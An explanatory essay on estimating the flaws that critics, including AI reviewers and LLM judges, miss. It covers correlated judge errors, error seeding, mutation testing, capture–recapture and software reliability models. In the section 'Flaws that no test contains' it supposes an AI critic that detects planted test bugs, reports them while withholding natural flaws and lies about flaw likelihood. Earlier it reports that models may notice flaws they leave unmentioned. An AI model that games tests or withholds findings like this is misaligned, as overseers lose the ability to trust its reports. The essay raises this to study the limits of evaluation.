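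The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model judge competition proofs, most of which were wrong. The model judged each proof five times, and the majority verdict decided whether it was accepted. With a general-purpose prompt, 18% of the accepted proofs were correct, compared with 58% with a stricter prompt taken from an agent that solves olympiad problems.

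Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of them in a single reading, and further readings added almost nothing. If each reading had missed errors independently, about 4% would have remained after four readings. In 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, a smaller model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight readings.

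Changing how the model read the proof helped more than repeating the reading. Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check the blocks one at a time. In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The model detected the gap when the two statements were side by side. On the refereed proofs, this method found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repetition.

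Some apparent false alarms are real errors that human graders missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined solutions that graders had marked correct but a model had rejected. Eight of ten objections from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and nine of twenty from GPT-5 identified a critical error, while eighteen of twenty from a small Qwen model were nonsense.

### Does a different critic help?

An and colleagues first used the same model to write and check proofs, in separate calls so that the verifier never saw the author's reasoning. The verifier still often passed subtle flaws, which they attributed to shared habits of reasoning. Their later record of 17 correct acceptances also came from one model in both roles, but by then the system had specialised verifiers for matters such as citations and whether the proof addressed the original problem. Using the same model is therefore a risk that good design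 can reduce.

In an audit of 300 proofs, Moshkov and colleagues measured how much a second critic helped. The version of Nemotron fine-tuned on examples had unanimously accepted eight proofs that the outside jury considered incorrect. The version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of those eight, while the more lenient general release rejected only two. Adding the general release to the other two versions removed no further errors and led to the rejection of two correct proofs.

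In the audit, the two-version panel accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but also rejected 81% of the correct ones. A panel this strict suits a search that can keep revising rejected drafts, but it would be a poor choice for reviewing work that someone can submit only once.

A critic from a different company than the writer can catch false claims, but tests suggest that such models still share many mistakes. In a single worked example, Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had OpenAI's Codex attack economic theory written by Claude Opus 4.8, and the pair caught three of its own false claims. In a larger test, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0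 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

If two judges each err with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability

e² + ρ·e(1 − e)

The second term is the dependence D from Gao and colleagues' formula. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.6% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in 4.8% of cases, so the second judge misses more than half of the first one's errors. Hossain and colleagues measured shared errors at 7.7 times the independent rate, which is close to the ratio in this example.

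They also express the loss as a number of independent judges. A panel of k judges with average correlation ρ carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or 1.8.

Agreement is convincing when the judges would probably have disagreed if they were wrong. Three people who learned a false fact from the same textbook will agree on it, so asking the third adds no evidence. Language models often learn from overlapping text and go through similar training afterwards, so they may share many errors in the same way. Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as different Gemini models did. Correcting for question difficulty changed the result little.

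Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Both experiments concern short judgments about text, so the exact correlations may not hold for proofs or code.

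Hossain and colleagues found more independent critics among weaker models. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models made many more mistakes. They therefore recommend testing a panel on a small set of cases with trusted answers, to see which mistakes its members share, before relying on their agreement.

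## How can one measure what a critic misses?

Measuring a critic's miss rate requires work with known flaws, because its clean reports do not show what it missed. The oldest method is to add the flaws deliberately. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in the early 1970s, and it became known as error seeding.

Suppose a team plants 25 flaws in a program and gives it to a critic without saying where they are. The critic finds 20 of them, or 80%, along with 40 natural flaws, which the programmers made by accident. If it finds natural flaws at the same rate, those 40 are 80% of the total, so the program had about 50 natural flaws and the critic missed about 10.

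With so few planted flaws, the estimate is rough. A critic that finds 20 out of 25 could have a true detection rate from 59% to 93%, at 95% confidence, so between about 3 and 27 flaws could remain. Planting more flaws narrows this range.

Planting flaws does not help if they are easier to find than the natural ones. Suppose the critic finds 80% of the planted flaws and 40 natural ones. If it also finds 80% of the natural flaws, there are 50 in total and 10 remain. If it finds only half of them, there are 80 in total and 40 remain. The team would see the same counts in both cases.

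### Planting flaws by machine

Mutation testing plants errors automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as < in place of ≤. Programmers call each altered copy a mutant, and say the tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. In the earlier program for the larger of two integers, "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", changing ≤ to < makes no difference, because the program returns the same value either way when x and y are equal. No test can kill this mutant, so it should not count as a miss. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) therefore removes such equivalent mutants before calculating the score. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 72, the score is 72 out of 90, or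 80%.

A score also depends on whether it counts mutants in code that the tests never run. One score in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) is 26% with those mutants and 41% without them.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Fuzzers often find artificial bugs more easily than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared the two kinds using eight fuzzers on 16 programs, with more than 733,000 hours of processor time. The fuzzers' median time to find a bug was shorter for the artificial ones. A miss rate measured on artificial bugs would therefore be too low for natural ones.

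Hand-planted flaws can instead make a critic look worse than it is. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes experiments by Andrews and colleagues in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. Hand-planted faults could make the same tests look worse than they were, presumably because people who plant faults try to hide them.

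Even well-chosen mutants may be a weaker guide to real faults than they seem. A larger set of tests usually kills more mutants and catches more real faults, so the two numbers rise together even if mutants are a poor model of real faults. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites work by Papadakis and colleagues, who found only weak correlations between the two once they controlled for the number of tests. A mutation score of 80% is therefore no reason to think that the tests catch 80% of real faults.

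One way to measure what a critic misses is to test it on flaws already found in real software. These can expose a blind spot that more searching would never reveal. In Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, triggered 8 of 54 known vulnerabilities when it ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours. It triggered no more than 8 on 50 cores for 24 hours, which is 33 times as much computing. The fuzzer had reached saturation with 46 vulnerabilities still undetected. On half of the programs, it had reached 95% of its final code coverage within 15 minutes.

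### Testing AI critics on known flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested an early AI critic by planting flaws in prose. They asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record what the flaw was. Other people then looked for problems. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could also read eight critiques written by a model, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws.

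Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can detect flaws it does not mention in its critiques. They had the model write pairs of answers and compared two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used the model's critiques, along with people's judgments of whether they were valid and how serious the flaws were. For summaries, using the estimates led to better choices than using the critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. For arithmetic and reading comprehension, using the critiques worked better.

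The model may have judged some summaries by their style without detecting any particular flaw, so the gap does not necessarily mean that it withheld anything. The gap still suggests the easy precaution of separately asking a critic how likely the work is to be flawed. If the critic reports no flaw but gives a 70% probability that the work is flawed, its clean report deserves little weight.

OpenAI's next test, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), used code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that others could check whether a critic had caught it. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

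McAleese and colleagues made these bugs unusually hard by asking the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They also used a second set of natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. A person had already spotted every bug in that set, so they were easier than average for people to find. Neither set gives the miss rate on ordinary code, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models really make.

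Like Mahmud's hardware reviewers, other critics can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what was wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the first error. Those models are old now, but the distinction matters for any critic in a find-and-fix loop, because repairing the wrong thing leaves the flaw in place.

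Nobody can count a critic's misses reliably when experts don't agree on what the flaws are. For 97 of 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the answer in the official key, and Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their results. They also tested critics on explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons. For these explanations, the human experts' account of the problem matched the reference account only 26% of the time.

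The newest test, in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), avoids both artificial flaws and disputed answers. It covers bugs that break a rule the program is supposed to follow, often without a crash that a fuzzer could detect. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the researchers took 21 real bugs discovered between 2016 and 2026, including nine in the SQLite database, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. The model had to supply an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently.

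The model tried four methods. It reviewed the code as an agent, attempted informal proofs that the code was correct, helped a fuzzer, and directed a symbolic execution engine, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which behaviour. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model which rule the program broke.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
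|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

Most of the misses in code review therefore came from not knowing what the program was supposed to do. Writing the rules down may help a team more than running the same reviewer again. A better model also helps. When reviewing code without a stated rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, so a miss rate soon goes out of date as models improve.

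The 11 out of 21 (52%) is an unreliable estimate of the chance of catching the next logic bug. Even if the 21 were a random sample of such bugs, the 95% range would run from about 30% to 74%. The model also had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers used the repaired version to check whether any of them worked. A new bug has no repaired version, so somebody has to work out which inputs, if any, reveal a real fault. A model may also have read about published bugs in training. Anthropic's team checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code.

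### Using one critic to measure another

A second critic can reveal some of the flaws the first one missed, without anyone planting flaws. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The 24% covers only answers CriticGPT flagged, so it is not the first reviewer's miss rate, but it does show that many of those answers were wrongly rated flawless.

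Capture–recapture estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between the flaws two critics find. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one critic finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second critic found 12 of the first one's 30 flaws, which is 40%. If it finds 40% of all flaws, its 20 must come from a total of 50. The two critics together have found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain. In general, if the critics find n₁ and n₂ flaws and b of these are the same, the estimated total is

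n₁n₂ / b

This is error seeding with the first critic's findings in place of planted flaws. These flaws arose naturally, which removes one objection to seeding. But a critic has already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the rest, and the second critic will do better on them than on flaws in general.

The effect can be large. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and two critics work independently, each with an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each critic will find about 90 flaws, and about 65 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. Together the critics have found about 115, so about 10 seem to remain, when the real number is about 85. Adding another 1,000 flaws that neither critic can find would not change the estimate.

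Since the early 1990s, software engineers have used the method on inspections in which several people separately read the same document or code. In 2000 Lionel Briand and colleagues compared its estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. Briand and colleagues recommended versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. These versions need several inspectors because they estimate the number of missed defects from how many people found each of the others.

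### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep

Two critics that work very differently should overlap less in the kinds of flaws they tend to find. In October 2026 Project Zero, a security research team at Google, compared two such critics of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. Big Sleep uses a language model to review new code changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted 45 vulnerabilities from Big Sleep and 37 from Fuzzilli between April and September.

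Big Sleep had filed more bug reports overall, 441 compared with 316, but Fuzzilli had filed more that were classed as vulnerabilities, 178 compared with 95. Some reports were duplicates that the reporting system had not recognised because the crashes looked slightly different. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that had led to a fix and were not marked as duplicates or as intended behaviour. Unrecognised duplicates are a particular problem for capture–recapture, because if both critics find the same bug and nobody notices, the measured overlap is too small and the estimated total is too high.

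Groß put the overlap between the bugs the two tools reported at 25%. That comparison tends to underestimate overlap, so Project Zero also ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%.

"Overlap" most naturally means the number of vulnerabilities that both tools found divided by the number that at least one tool found. An overlap of 25% then means that both tools found about 16 of 66 vulnerabilities. The formula gives a total of about 102, so neither tool found about 36 of them. An overlap of 60% would mean that both found about 31 of 51, which gives a total of about 54 and leaves about 3 unfound. If the percentages were instead shares of one tool's findings, the estimated totals would be higher.

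| What the overlap is a share of | Estimated total at 25% | Estimated total at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything either tool found | 102 | 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 148 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 75 |

These totals only illustrate how sensitive the method is. They are not a serious estimate of how many vulnerabilities V8 has, because the 60% comes from a different set of bugs than the 45 and 37.

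V8 also breaks the method's assumptions. Biologists put the marked fish back, but V8's developers fix a bug once they know about it, so the slower tool may never find it. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, whereas Big Sleep runs once a day. The code also kept changing over the six months. The tools' different strengths reduce their overlap and make the estimate too high, while their shared tendency to find easy bugs makes it too low. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Groß concludes only that, on either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, so he recommends using both.

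### Flaws that no test contains

A team can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of. Someone testing critics on Bentley's binary search in the 1990s might have planted loops that stop one step early or markers that move the wrong way. A critic could have found all of these and still missed the overflow. Collections of past bugs are broader, but they too contain only flaws that somebody found.

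A critic might also recognise that it is being tested. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so planted bugs evidently carry some sign that they were planted. A critic could use such signs to report every planted bug while withholding the natural ones it wanted to hide.

In the example with 25 planted flaws, such a critic would report all 25. If it also reported 40 natural flaws, the team would calculate that the program had only 40 and that none remained, no matter how many others the critic had withheld. A second critic could expose some of the withheld flaws, provided it did not withhold the same ones. Asking the first critic how likely the program is to be flawed would not help, since it could lie about that too.

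## Can the record of past bugs show how many remain?

A team usually knows when it found each bug, even if it has never planted a flaw or brought in a second critic. If testing turned up 40 bugs in the first week and three in the fourth, it seems likely that few are left. Statisticians try to estimate how many with software reliability growth models. Each model is a formula for how discoveries slow down as repairs proceed. Statisticians choose the values in the formula that best fit the record, then extend the resulting curve into the future.

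In these models, a bug is a mistake in the code, and a failure is an occasion when a bug makes the program do the wrong thing. In *A General Introduction to Software Reliability*, van Pul describes the kind of test the models assume. Testers run the program on random inputs that resemble real use. When it fails, they stop the clock, repair the bug and start the clock again, so the record consists of the running times at which failures occurred. Because the inputs resemble real use, the failure rate in testing also measures the remaining risk for users.

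### Four models

The best-known models date from between 1972 and 1984. The oldest, by Jelinski and Moranda, starts with a program that has N bugs, each of which causes failures at the same rate, φ. Bugs cause failures independently of one another, and every repair succeeds at once without adding a new bug. After k repairs, N − k bugs remain, so the program fails at the rate

φ(N − k)

With 100 bugs and φ = 0.02 per hour, the program fails twice an hour at first and once an hour after 50 repairs. Each repair lowers the rate by the same 0.02 failures per hour.

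Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 describes the expected number of bugs found by time t as a smooth curve:

a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected total number of bugs and b is the rate at which testing finds each of them. The actual number found varies randomly around the curve. If a = N and b = φ, the curve also gives the average number of bugs found over time in a program that meets Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions. The failure rate is abe^(−bt), which halves at regular intervals, about every 35 hours if b is 0.02 per hour. The curve levels off at a, so fitting it to a record of past bugs gives an estimate of the total, and subtracting the bugs already found gives an estimate of how many remain.

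Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 has no such ceiling. The expected number of bugs found by time t is

(1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and θ is the proportion by which each repair lowers the current rate. If θ is 0.0173, every repair lowers the rate by about 1.7% of whatever it is at the time. Early repairs therefore help much more than late ones. A logarithm grows ever more slowly but without limit, so this model gives no total number of bugs.

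Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model assumes that each repair gives the program a new failure rate, drawn at random from a range of possible rates. If the program is improving, the range shifts towards lower rates as repairs accumulate, so the time between failures tends to increase. But any one repair can still raise the failure rate, which allows for repairs that add bugs.

### Two curves that agree until hour 100

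Suppose a team tests a program for 100 hours and finds 86 bugs, at an initial rate of two an hour. A Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour fits that record, and so does a Musa–Okumoto curve with λ₀ = 2 per hour and θ = 0.0173.

| Hours of testing | Bugs found, Goel–Okumoto | Bugs found, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63 | 58 |
| 100 | 86 | 86 |
| 200 | 98 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 206 |

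During the first 100 hours, the curves never differ by more than about five bugs. Chance alone would typically move the count at hour 50 by about eight, so the record gives the team little reason to prefer either curve. But the first curve implies that about 14 bugs remain at hour 100, while the second predicts 120 more by hour 1,000 and others after that.

The two curves' predictions differ much less for the near future. At hour 100, the first predicts one new bug every 3.7 hours and the second one every 2.2 hours. Another 100 hours of testing would probably show which curve fits better, because the first predicts 12 more bugs in that time and the second predicts 33. But someone who has to decide at hour 100 whether to release the program doesn't have those results.

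The Musa–Okumoto curve for the number of bugs found rises without limit, but every real program has a finite number of bugs, so the curve must eventually overestimate. Knowing this doesn't help the team estimate how many bugs remain if the program has thousands and nobody will ever test it long enough to reach that point.

### Checking a model against the next failure

A team can test a model on its own record of failures. For each past failure, the team fits the model only to the earlier failures and uses it to predict the wait until that one. Suppose the model repeatedly gives a 10% chance that the next failure will come within an hour. If the failure comes within an hour in about one case in ten, the predictions are sound. If it comes that soon in three cases in ten, the model is too optimistic, and the team can adjust later predictions.

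Littlewood reported in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996) that none of the models is always accurate. But he thought such checks and adjustments usually make it possible to measure reliability accurately from failure data and to know that the figures can be trusted. More realistic assumptions do not guarantee better predictions. A model Littlewood developed after Jelinski and Moranda's allows bugs to differ in how often they cause failures, but according to van Pul, its estimates are no better than theirs on many data sets.

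The models have succeeded at predicting the failure rate in the near future, not the number of bugs left. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, agreed that the models can estimate reliability accurately when suitable data exist. But they doubted the techniques for estimating the number of remaining bugs, and added that even a correct number would not show how reliable the program is, because bugs differ so much in how often they cause failures.

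They also describe three limits of the models. First, testers often find it hard to imitate real use, and for some products, such as office software, real use keeps changing.

Fitting a trend also assumes that repairs will keep working as they have so far. A trend fitted to 86 successful repairs can't reveal that the 87th has broken something. For this reason, the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch, as Angluin's method does.

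The third limit is time. To show by these methods that a program averages x hours between failures, a team may need to test it for several hundred times that long. A program that should fail only once a year could need several centuries of total running time, though the team may be able to divide it among many machines.

### Most bugs hardly ever cause a failure

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the failures that customers had reported in the company's software. He estimated that the rates at which individual bugs caused failures ranged over several orders of magnitude, and that most bugs caused them very rarely. Most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a small number of bugs that caused frequent failures, which turned up early in a product's life. Once a product's customers had together used it for some hundreds of months, Adams thought the typical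 customer would do better to repair only the bugs that had caused trouble. Installing every available repair could introduce new errors.

Fixing many bugs may barely improve reliability. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Two of them each cause a failure every 100 hours on average, and the other 98 each cause one every 100,000 hours. The program fails about once every 48 hours. If a team fixes 90 of the rare bugs, it will still fail about once every 50 hours. Fixing only the two frequent ones would reduce that to about once every 1,000 hours, although 98 bugs would remain.

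Testing that resembles real use would probably find the two frequent bugs first. An AI reviewer that reads the source code doesn't tend to find frequent bugs first, because a bug that users never meet can be as easy to spot in the code as one they meet daily. A long list of repaired bugs is therefore weak evidence that a program has become more reliable, unless someone also knows how often those bugs caused failures.

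Adams's data led Brady, Anderson and Ball to ask, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), why large systems become reliable so slowly. A bug that causes failures at rate ε survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). If every bug had the same rate, the program's failure rate would fall exponentially, as in Goel and Okumoto's model.

Suppose instead that the rates vary widely, with equal numbers of bugs causing a failure every 100 to 1,000 hours, every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on through many such bands. After 1,000 hours of testing, the bugs that cause a failure every ten hours are almost certainly gone, and those that cause one every million hours add very few failures. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that each cause one about every 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, most come from bugs that each cause one about every 10,000 hours. There are as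 many of these bugs as there were of the earlier ones, but each causes a tenth as many failures, so the program fails a tenth as often.

In mathematical terms, the density of bugs with rate ε is k/ε, where k is a constant. Each surviving bug adds ε to the program's failure rate, so the total after t hours of testing is

∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t

with the integral taken over all rates from zero upwards. Ten times as much testing makes the program only ten times as reliable. On the Goel–Okumoto curve in the example above, the failure rate would fall about 66 million times between hour 100 and hour 1,000.

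Brady and colleagues argue that the failure rate of large systems generally follows k/t over the range of testing times that matters in practice. The density k/ε matches Adams's measurements for the rarer bugs, though the frequent ones follow a somewhat different pattern. The result also agrees with reliability engineers' rule of thumb that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for an average of 10,000 hours without failing.

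The Musa–Okumoto curve has nearly the same shape, since its failure rate approaches 1/(θt) as testing continues. In the example, 1/θ is about 58, so each doubling of the testing time reveals about 40 more bugs. When discoveries become rarer on such a curve, it is mainly because the team has been testing for a long time.

The record also depends on who did the testing. Brady and colleagues observed that a debugging team soon finds few new bugs, but another tester given the same program often quickly finds several important ones. Their explanation is that different testers' inputs reach different parts of the program. If a team runs all its tests on one tenth of a program, that tenth ends up as reliable as if the whole program had received ten times as many tests, while the rest remains untested. A curve fitted to one team's discoveries can therefore show how close that team is to running out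 of bugs it can find, but not what a different critic would find. The AI bug finders of 2026 were a new kind of critic for programs that fuzzers and people had already tested for years.

### A limit that needs no curve

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) describes a way to put an upper bound on the failure rate without choosing a curve or knowing how often each bug causes failures. The bound depends only on N, the number of bugs at the start, and T, how long the program has run while people fixed bugs as they appeared.

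Consider one bug with failure rate λ. It survives for time T with probability e^(−λT). If it survives, it adds λ to the program's future failure rate, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

λe^(−λT)

A bug with a very high λ contributes little, because testing has almost certainly exposed it. A bug with a very low λ also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst bug lies in between. To find it, set the derivative with respect to λ equal to zero:

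e^(−λT)(1 − λT) = 0

This gives λ = 1/T, so the most harmful bug is one that would cause one failure, on average, in exactly the time that the program has run. Putting 1/T back into the expected contribution gives 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No bug can contribute more than that on average, so N bugs together can contribute at most

N/(eT)

For a program that started with 100 bugs and has run for 10,000 hours, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.00368 failures an hour, about one failure in 272 hours. The limit applies whatever mixture of frequent and rare bugs the program had.

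The limit is an average over what testing might have found. In the worst case, each of the 100 bugs would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours, and about 37 would survive. With bad luck, 46 might survive, and the program would fail about once in 217 hours.

The program will usually fail less often than this, because the bugs are unlikely to all have the most harmful rate. If the 100 bugs were instead spread evenly over ten bands of failure rates, each spanning a factor of ten, and the most harmful rate were well inside the range, the k/t rule would give about one failure in 2,300 hours.

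To derive the limit, Bishop and Bloomfield assume that repairing one bug leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. They also assume that different bugs cause failures on different inputs, so their rates add up, and that someone notices every failure and immediately repairs the bug that caused it. The operational profile must also stay the same, but it changed for Java's binary search when people began to search longer lists.

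If a bug typically causes d failures before anyone repairs it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). With d = 10, the program in the example could fail as often as once every 27 hours. The limit does not cover wrong results that users never recognise as failures.

The limit also depends directly on N, which somebody has to estimate by other means, and those estimates can be badly wrong. In the earlier capture–recapture example, the estimate would have stayed at about 125 bugs even if the program had 1,200, and a limit calculated from it would then be almost ten times too low.

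Even with a good estimate of N, high reliability takes a long time to establish this way. A program that started with 100 bugs may need up to 368 years of use and repair before it has a 90% chance of running for a year without a failure. A vendor with a thousand installations would accumulate that much use in about four and a half months, if customers report their failures and use the software in similar ways.

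### Do security holes run out?

These methods suit users who run into bugs by accident. An attacker looks for them on purpose, so a security hole that ordinary use would expose once in a million years can still be dangerous. Security therefore depends more on how many holes remain and whether finding and fixing them makes the next one harder to find.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that people find fewer vulnerabilities in a program as it ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he used a public database of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003. He chose four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and counted the vulnerabilities found in each one every quarter after its release. He tried fitting a straight line and a Goel–Okumoto curve to the counts, and neither showed a significant decline for any of the four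 systems. The Windows counts were so irregular that the statistical software could not fit the Goel–Okumoto curve.

Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year in which they first appeared. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, discoveries fell as the vulnerabilities aged, and a Goel–Okumoto curve gave a total of 1,521, which would mean people had already found more than nine in ten. But he warned that pooling exaggerates the decline. A program released in 2000 could not have a five-year-old vulnerability before the data ended, so old vulnerabilities were bound to look scarce.

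Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. His data also could not establish one, because two of the four systems had only 39 and 51 vulnerabilities, too few to show a decline unless it was steep. If a program has so many vulnerabilities that repairs hardly reduce their number, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as an honest researcher. Announcing that vulnerability may then help attackers more than it protects users.

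In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) looked for the decline with better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, over seven and a half years from May 1998. The database that Rescorla used often didn't record which old versions of a program contained a vulnerability, so Ozment and Schechter searched OpenBSD's earlier source code to find when each one first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the study, 87 were already in the version the study started with.

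Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. These counts leave out one of the 87. The 95% ranges, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be chance. But the decline was slow. Half of the original vulnerabilities that were found took more than 2.6 years to find, and 61% of the code in the final version had not changed since the start.

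Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven growth models to the dates. Only Musa's logarithmic model both matched the data and predicted each next report acceptably well. According to this model, the rate of discovery fell from one vulnerability every 20 days to one every 42. Their software estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would put the total at about 129.

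That percentage is less reliable than the decline, because the logarithmic curve that best described past discoveries never levels off at a total. If we extend the curve using the discovery rates that Ozment and Schechter report, it passes 129 about six years after the study ended and keeps rising, so it gives no reason to expect the discoveries to stop.

The decline also does not prove that holes had become harder to find. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill. If half as many people had searched in the second half of the study, reports might have fallen in the same way even if the supply of holes had not shrunk. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found some evidence that effort and repairs move together. For Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people who contributed security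 repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. This does not show which caused the other, since more repairs may simply require more people.

The choice of OpenBSD also limits the result. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because, if even its developers had not reduced the rate of discovery, less careful developers probably hadn't either. But OpenBSD's improvement doesn't show that other systems improved.

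Shi, Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, which followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. In both, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from one release to the next. Newly written code showed no such steady improvement, so much of the gain came from repairs to old code, while each release could introduce new vulnerabilities.

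Shi and colleagues counted a vulnerability against every release that contained it, including releases that came out long before anyone found it. The newest releases may therefore appear to have fewer vulnerabilities than they do. In OpenBSD, half of the vulnerabilities went unrepaired for more than 477 days after the release that introduced them, and one in ten for more than seven years.

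## How much failure-free testing justifies trust in the final version?

A team that fits a curve to past failures assumes that repairs will keep working as they have so far. To avoid relying on this assumption, the team can treat the final version as a new program and run it on fresh tests.

Suppose the program fails on a random input with probability p. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

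(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so

p ≈ 3/n

A program that passes 3,000 tests without a failure fails on at most about one input in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Reaching 99% confidence in the same bound takes about 4,600 tests. As with Angluin's bound for many rounds of repair, this holds only if the tests come from real use and someone judges every result correctly.

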